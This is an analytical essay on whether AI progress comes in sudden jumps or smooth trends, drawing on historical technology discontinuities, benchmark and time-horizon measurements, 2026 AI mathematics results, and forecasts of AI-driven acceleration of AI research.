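Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that evolution had produced a brain general enough for nuclear engineering without selecting humans for it. He inferred that some small design changes must have very wide effects, and that AI researchers might come across one too. He also denied that a slightly worse design must be nearly as useful, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the machinery of a human brain but much less than a tenth of the effect on the world.

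This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weak evidence about whether researchers would find one before many lesser improvements. Christiano's reply seems strongest for abilities that developers measure and customers pay for. It is weaker for an ability nobody is aiming at, which could appear as a by-product of training for something else, much as the human ability to do engineering did.

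*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities took off when culture let people pass on what they had learned, while individual brains improved smoothly. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning dies with them. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

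Pope argues that AI training has no comparable store of discarded learning. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and each new model uses far more than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering the computing power used on all earlier models would add only 11 per cent to the latest run. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI systems either contributing to AI research or gathering their own training data, but expects either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

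The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy and drew long replies from critics. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of it misleading about evolutionary history, especially the claim that other animals pass on information only through their genes. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching older ones, so some culture existed before humans did. Something else must explain why human culture kept building on itself, and a change in the brain is one candidate. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the essay's broader conclusion that forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about how fast AI will develop. Explaining one event in evolution does not rule out using others as evidence, and few historical comparisons would be usable if it did.

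The second objection seems right, but it does not make the human example good evidence that AI will advance in jumps. If culture removed a bottleneck, anyone who expects AI to repeat the human leap should be able to name the corresponding bottleneck in AI. Human research labour is the most plausible one, and its role can be debated without comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### How often have technologies jumped?

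Other technologies provide a larger sample than one species. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for past advances that arrived far ahead of trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / previous yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has risen in five years by as much as the earlier trend would have added in 100, which is a 95-year discontinuity. For exponential trends, the researchers made the same comparison using percentage growth. They counted discontinuities of more than 10 years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand out.

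| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 large, robust discontinuities in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, intercontinental missiles and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

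Almost a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but each trend averaged only about one such jump per thousand years. Even this rate is a loose upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* classes 12 of 50 technologies as having a "big" discontinuity. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the post supposes, the share falls from 24 to 8 per cent.

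Many of the jumps depend on what is measured and which earlier trend is assumed. The telegraph cable of 1858 carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week, but a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight but showed no clear gain in energy per unit of cost. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend in size if ships were growing exponentially, and 11 to 13 years ahead if they were already following the steeper curve that fits warships of the time.

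The jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, than in measures closer to its purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's point that progress is smoother when people aim directly at the thing being measured, though Grace had not tested that explanation.

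Some jumps came from steady progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But no aeroplane could yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so none counted towards the record for crossing it. Speed and range both kept improving, and when an aeroplane crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the later jump from intercontinental missiles in the same way.

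AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no jump in either equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The first was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The second was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

Two trends are a small sample, and measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a discovery that cut the requirement tenfold at once would be only a little over two years ahead of trend. A 10-year discontinuity would require a cut of about 33,000-fold.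 A jump could therefore transform the AI industry without appearing in a survey like this one.

Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as at least one of those changes. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. If this pattern is real, a jump is often the start of faster progress, whereas punctuated equilibrium would predict a return to stasis. Pyramid heights fit punctuated equilibrium better, because they grew rapidly for a century and then nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years.

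### Many subproblems, averages and bottlenecks

Shah and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, cite this survey to argue for what they call "approximate continuity". They expect general AI abilities to improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, but not necessarily over calendar time. If AI systems began to do most AI research, abilities might leap within months, but this would still be continuous by their definition because research effort would have leapt too. Continuity in this sense may not help people who have to respond to the new systems, although Shah and colleagues expect AI to help with safety work as well.

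The main argument against expecting such jumps is that a heavily funded field divides its work among many subproblems. If the subproblems contribute separately to overall performance, a breakthrough in one barely improves the total. If they all depend on one another, the unsolved ones still limit overall performance. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes a single large advance harder to find later.

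The averaging argument depends on how independent the subproblems are. Suppose progress on each of n subproblems varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If progress on each subproblem has standard deviation σ, average progress across 100 independent subproblems has a standard deviation of σ/10. With a correlation of only 0.25 between subproblems, it is about half of σ, and adding more subproblems hardly reduces it. Shah and colleagues reasonably expect progress to be "at least partially decorrelated". But they also describe a trend from specialised programs to general systems that do many tasks, and improving one general model can raise its performance on all its tasks at once.

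Bottlenecks prevent early jumps, but removing the last one can cause a jump. Suppose a research project has ten stages that each take a month. Making one stage instant cuts the project from ten months to nine. Making nine instant cuts it to one month, and speeding up the last stage would then make the project enormously faster. Bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against jumps while AI is weak at many parts of a job. The argument is weaker when AI is excellent at all but one part, as with the machine that needs a fifth component.

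Evidence from language models suggests that average performance across tasks improves smoothly. Shah and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the target model. Owen's forecasts of broad benchmarks were less accurate, with errors of up to 20 percentage points over a tenfold increase in computing power. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model family went from chance to above 90 per cent in one step. They describe two, one in mathematical word problems and one in a task designed to mislead language models, and each step involved a roughly tenfold increase in training computation.

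Shah and colleagues' safety plans can tolerate unexpected jumps in AI progress that are moderate in size, rare and confined to narrow abilities. The researchers worry more about someone outside an AI company discovering a cheap technique that greatly improves a model already in public use, since millions of people would have the new abilities before anyone had tested them.

They also make an exception for paradigm shifts. A sufficiently different approach to AI could replace the whole set of subproblems and bring a new rate of progress, so progress under the old approach would be little help in predicting progress under the new one. They think such a shift is unlikely, partly because so much money and expertise is tied to the current approach, but they acknowledge that many have happened before. This is a large exception, because many people who predict a jump have a new paradigm in mind.

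### How much came from a few ideas?

The transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, is one candidate for a jump in AI's progress. It replaced an older design called the LSTM in most language models. If most of the field's progress came from a few ideas like this, averaging over many small contributions would describe it poorly.

Ho and colleagues estimated their eight-month figure, which has an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Because their method fits one steady rate to the whole period, it can't show whether the improvement came in steps. They also estimated that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of between 3 and 46, which is a major part of the total improvement but far from all of it.

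In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over the same period to particular innovations. When they removed innovations one at a time from small models, the innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. Larger-scale comparisons explained much more, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power. By extrapolating to large models, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

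When a design's advantage grows with scale, progress looks much more concentrated but isn't sudden. Suppose a new design halves the computing power needed at first, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. Shah and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which is about a millionfold over ten years. By then, the design would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 128. Historians could fairly credit the whole gain to a single idea, even though efficiency doubled at the start and then improved smoothly for a decade.

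Reasoning models are the more recent candidate for a jump. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024. Shah and colleagues report that it ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming problems and among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad. These results show that o1 was very capable, but they don't show how far ahead of the previous trend it was. A separate analysis of dozens of benchmarks found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, five months before o1 came out. The estimated date may not be precise enough to rule out reasoning models as the cause, but even if they were, a faster pace is a change in the trend's slope rather than a jump.

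### Are the eras of AI measured or chosen afterwards?

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) applies the biological theory to AI's whole history. It divides that history into five eras, named partly after geological ones, each ending with an event that displaced the dominant approach.

| Era | Years | Event that ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | A conference at Dartmouth College |
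| Paleozoic (symbolic) | 1956–1986 | The collapse of expert systems |
| Mesozoic (statistical) | 1986–2012 | AlexNet |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | The transformer |
| Generative AI | 2017–present | None so far |

The boundaries are very different kinds of events: one is a meeting, one is the failure of a type of product, and two are new network designs. Baciak and colleagues also divide the current era into shorter epochs, whose boundaries include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the release of o1. ChatGPT changed the number of people using AI far more than it changed what AI could do.

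To measure an era, researchers would have to choose a quantity, follow it through time and show that a model with breaks fits better than a smooth one, as Hunt did with fossils. Baciak and colleagues call their scheme descriptive. They propose a mathematical test for a transition but leave its full calibration to future work. Let p be each AI system's share of use in each setting. Their test looks for a rapid rise in

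H = −Σ p ln p

which is larger when use is spread over more systems. This would measure a change in adoption, which can be sudden even when ability improves steadily. The test could also miss a takeover. If two systems have half the users each and a newcomer takes 98 per cent, leaving them 1 per cent apiece, H falls from 0.69 to 0.11. It rises briefly while users are switching, but yearly readings might not catch that.

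The AI Impacts data provide a rough independent check on these eras. AlexNet marks the end of the third era, but it was less than ten years ahead of the trend even in ImageNet, the contest that made it famous. The chess series spans three of the four boundaries and shows no discontinuity of more than ten years at any of them. This does not prove that the eras are imaginary, because chess is only one task and became marginal to the field. The eras are a reasonable summary of which methods researchers preferred, but they are not evidence that ability stood still between the boundaries. A forecaster who used them to predict the next transition would be extending a pattern that people identified in hindsight.

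### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. This looked like a jump, and it is a useful test of what we can infer about ability from a jump in results.

On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Under the hypothesis, on which many other results depended, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture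 about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

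On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a method for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear limits. The number of arithmetic steps in the method does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions. A computer checked this proof too.

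If AI systems suddenly start solving many open mathematical problems, their ability may have jumped, or it may have risen steadily and passed many thresholds close together. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one point a month, and it solves a problem as soon as its ability matches the problem's difficulty. Mathematicians have already solved everything up to difficulty 100, and there are five famous open problems at each level from 101 to 110. An AI that starts at 90 will solve no open problems for ten months, then five a month for the next ten. This burst occurs at a constant rate of improvement because people have already solved all the problems below the AI's level until it passes 100. The first transatlantic flight was also a jump that came from gradual improvement passing a threshold.

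A third possibility is that the companies tried harder. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 1 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and will almost certainly solve it in 100,000. Once one famous result shows that the effort is worthwhile, a company has good reason to spend far more on the next.

Some of the evidence favours a build-up. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A lot of improvement therefore came before the famous results, though two scores aren't enough to tell whether it was gradual. OpenAI also published intermediate results.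 *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) recounts the release on 6 October of algorithms that slightly beat the long-standing speed for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, December 2026) describes the full answer, published on 24 November: in the standard model of such algorithms, about n√(log n) operations are enough to transform n numbers, and no method can use fewer.

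The 3-SAT result is also evidence against a breakthrough at only one company. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that one of its models found the core of a refutation without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. The close timing suggests that both companies' models were capable enough by then. It does not show how quickly they became so, and both companies might have recently adopted the same new training method.

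The range of subjects is the best argument for a jump, since prime numbers, logic problems and optimisation have little in common. But a general system that improves steadily would also improve in all of them. The results are also less independent than they look, because the two optimisation problems are closely related. And the dates are announcement dates, which companies can group however they like.

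To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the dates of the discoveries, the number of failed attempts and the computing power used on each problem. They would also need to choose a set of open problems in advance, rank them by difficulty and give them to every new model with the same budget. If ability is rising steadily, each model should solve slightly harder problems than the last and make partial progress on those just out of reach. After a real jump, one model would solve problems at many levels of difficulty where its predecessor had made no progress.

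The strongest test would copy Blount's experiment with the frozen bacteria. A company that has kept its older models could run each one thousands of times on the problems that newer models solved in October and November. Models trained before the solutions appeared can't have learned them from the published proofs. If the success rate rises gradually from one version to the next, the burst came from thresholds or from extra attempts. If it stays at zero through several versions and then jumps to a high level in the next, with the same number of attempts and computing power, mathematical ability itself jumped.

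## Forecasting and measuring AI progress that may jump

A company could rerun its old models to find out whether a past burst of results was a jump. Forecasters and safety testers need to know sooner, from whatever scores exist at the time. The choice of measure can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a real jump.

### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark has a lowest and a highest possible score, so steady improvement looks fast in the middle of the range and slow at either end. Steady progress could therefore have produced the apparent leap in the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which rose from about 5 to 97.6 per cent in the 14 months to September 2026. The score would rise by that much if the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew by about 61 per cent every month.

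| Months since launch | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 26% | 70% | 94% | 97.6% | 99.6% |

The score gains 44 points between months 4 and 8 but only 2 between months 14 and 18, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models from better ones. A real jump in mathematical ability after September could raise the score by at most 2.4 points.

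All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite problem, since it hides early progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. A run is a long series of fights, and one defeat ends it, so a small gain in each fight compounds over the run, just as a small gain in accuracy per token compounds over a long answer.

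### Steps that come from release dates

Outsiders usually see a company's progress only when it releases a model. Google went more than seven months without releasing a new model above its smaller "Flash" class. Gemini 4 Argon, released at the end of September 2026, scored 53 on a combined index of tests, compared with 30 for the previous model above Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Steady internal progress of about three points a month would have produced the same 23-point gain. The best Flash model had already scored 41, so anyone who followed both kinds of model saw about half of the gain before September.

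Frequent releases distort charts too, because a company that releases every small upgrade will seem to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes one correction, drawing a straight line between record-setting releases and reading off a value for every day. This stops busy periods from counting for more than quiet ones, but it makes a real jump look gradual. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways and checked that the main conclusions held in all of them.

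### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers can get around saturation by combining easy and hard tests into an index. Epoch AI built one for mathematics with a formula from educational testing. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. If a is 1, a model two units below a question's difficulty has a 12 per cent chance of answering it, a model at the same level has a 50 per cent chance, and a model two units above has an 88 per cent chance. When models have mastered the easy questions, the hard ones still tell them apart.

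The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a similar scale. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, just behind the two leaders. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 166 is not 10 per cent better than one that scores 151.

It is harder to say whether ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, because they do only if the formula has the right shape for every test. The mix of tests also changes over time. If researchers add many coding and mathematics benchmarks just as companies begin training models specifically for those subjects, the index can rise faster even if other abilities keep improving at the same pace. An index is therefore good evidence about which model is ahead, but weaker evidence about whether progress has sped up.

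### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a person. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The model may finish much faster or slower than a person would.

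METR's original data showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and noted that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts it at about 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

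The doubling time of this trend is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the same applied to the new figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then have misleadingly short times.

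Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In the version of the test METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

The same proportional increase in an AI model's time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved evenly would pass quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes and seem to jump.

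### A change of slope or a jump in level?

A jump in level puts progress ahead of the old trend once, after which it continues at the old rate. A change of slope leaves the level alone at first but alters the rate. If a score y rises by b a year until time T, the score afterwards is

y = a + bt + J + c(t − T)

where a is the starting level, J is the size of the jump and c is the change in yearly progress. Suppose an index has been gaining 15 points a year. The table shows how far ahead of the old trend it would be after a jump of 15 points, and after a doubling of the rate.

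| Time since the change | Jump of 15 points | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 3.75 |
| 1 year | 15 | 15 |
| 2 years | 15 | 30 |

After exactly a year, the two are at the same level, so only the scores before and after that point can distinguish them. The difference matters more for longer-range forecasts.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for both kinds of change by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to four measures of AI ability. To avoid choosing a curve that merely fits the past, it fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

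On three of the four measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and earlier models gave the best forecasts. In those fits, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The analysis of dozens of benchmarks, by contrast, found only a faster pace from around April 2024. But several other accelerating curves gave forecasts nearly as good as the separate lines, so this test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it jumped.

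The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be real but not apply to AI in general.

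### Is progress speeding up now?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

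The main public evidence of the current acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

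The figures are good evidence that something has sped up at Anthropic, but the explanation for the speedup rests largely on METR's judgement. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model than Anthropic had released before, with no other change in pace. Adding unreleased models rules out that explanation, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit well. If that is right, part of the apparent doubling in the rate of progress was a one-time gain, and forecasts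 that project the full doubled rate will be too high.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, gives as a main finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Decrypt adds in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's internal index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

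Both companies could be right, because they use different indices and may use AI for research to different degrees. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers falls between their figures. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the two companies' unreleased models on the same tests.

### A worked forecast

To reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the best time horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/27, or about 6.2. That takes log₂ 6.2 = 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about nine and a half months from November 2026, until early September 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around June 2028.

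These two dates make the forecast look more certain than it is, because each assumes a constant doubling time and no jumps. To allow for a change in the rate, the forecast could assign a 50 per cent chance that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a 25 per cent chance that it returns to 7 and a 25 per cent chance that it falls to 1.8. It could also include a 2 per cent chance each month of a one-off jump that multiplies the horizon by four. Once the ordinary trend has reached 42 hours, such a jump would be enough to reach the 167-hour target.

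| Months from November 2026 | Fixed 3.6-month doubling | With uncertain slope | With uncertain slope and jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| 9 | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| 18 | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Uncertainty about the slope turns the forecast from a single date into a range of about 5 to 18 months. Allowing for jumps adds a small chance of reaching the target within the first few months, which matters little for planning a product but a lot for planning a safety test. The final column still reaches 100 per cent only because the example leaves out long stalls.

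The probabilities in this example are invented, and the probability of a jump is the hardest to estimate. AI Impacts' survey of past technologies doesn't provide it, because the survey included only jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and a fourfold jump is worth about seven months at the current pace. The rule of thumb for waits between records doesn't provide it either, because the rule covers records of any size.

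Many forecasters also expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If each took 10 per cent less, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 8.7 months instead of 9.5. It would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in 17 months instead of 22. Disagreements about the shape of the curve therefore matter mainly for longer forecasts.

It is also unclear what a model with a given horizon could do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of their earlier method, because perhaps no finite horizon on METR's tasks would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

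### The argument that AI will speed up its own development

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each improvement could speed up the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh this feedback against the fact that researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The feedback is the stronger effect if r, the returns to research, is above 1. For example, if software efficiency doubles every 8 months while research effort doubles every 10, r is 10/8, or 1.25.

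In Shah and colleagues' simple model of this feedback, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and r is 1.25, each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the tenth takes under two months. If r is 0.8 instead, each takes 19 per cent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes more than two years. Even in the explosive case, progress accelerates steadily, though a chart with one point a year might show it as a jump.

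Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1, because software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing. They acknowledged that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each model would slow the process, but thought researchers could find ways around both. For most kinds of software, the estimates of r that Shah and colleagues cite are too close to 1 to be sure whether r is above it.

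Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much research labour it implies. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be advancing perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace.

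The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. With a labour exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the required increase would be 10 to 39 times, and with 0.7 it would be about 3 to 5 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR has found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Kwa (2026) separately infers that researchers' output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. This lower bound is compatible with Cotra's figure but doesn't confirm it.

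The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid progress. They all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

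The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising forecasts in light of new evidence is sensible, but shifts this large suggest that the next report could move the dates by another year or more.

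The feedback argument makes testable predictions. If AI research is compounding, Anthropic's rate should keep rising as its models improve. If the rate stays at twice the old one through 2027 despite much better models, that would suggest diminishing returns are cancelling the feedback. Evidence that other companies had automated as much of their research as Anthropic and seen no speed-up would also weaken the argument.

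### The sceptics' evidence

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with the work that AI does inside companies. Naam converted models' index scores into METR-style time horizons, but for an 80 per cent success rate. These horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

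The gap matters much less if it stays constant. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam also claims, more importantly, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, however. The choice of an 80 per cent success rate also matters, since real requests can be vague or impossible. If a fifth of them were impossible, no model could do better than 80 per cent at any task length. Several more reports from inside companies would count strongly against Naam's case if they showed internal horizons doubling as fast as METR's.

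Other sceptics stress the difference between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. METR's November update included both. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these shortfalls were no surprise. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap is better evidence of models' current ability than of the trend.

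In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how soon AI affects society. On this view, a sudden jump in ability could still change the economy gradually. Evidence against it would be AI taking over whole kinds of open-ended work within months of becoming able to do them.

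Neither side's evidence rules out the other's conclusion. AI could speed up the parts of research that have checkable answers, as METR found at Anthropic, and still be poor at choosing what to study. How much that would limit overall progress depends on whether choosing what to study is a bottleneck.

### What this means for forecasts and safety tests

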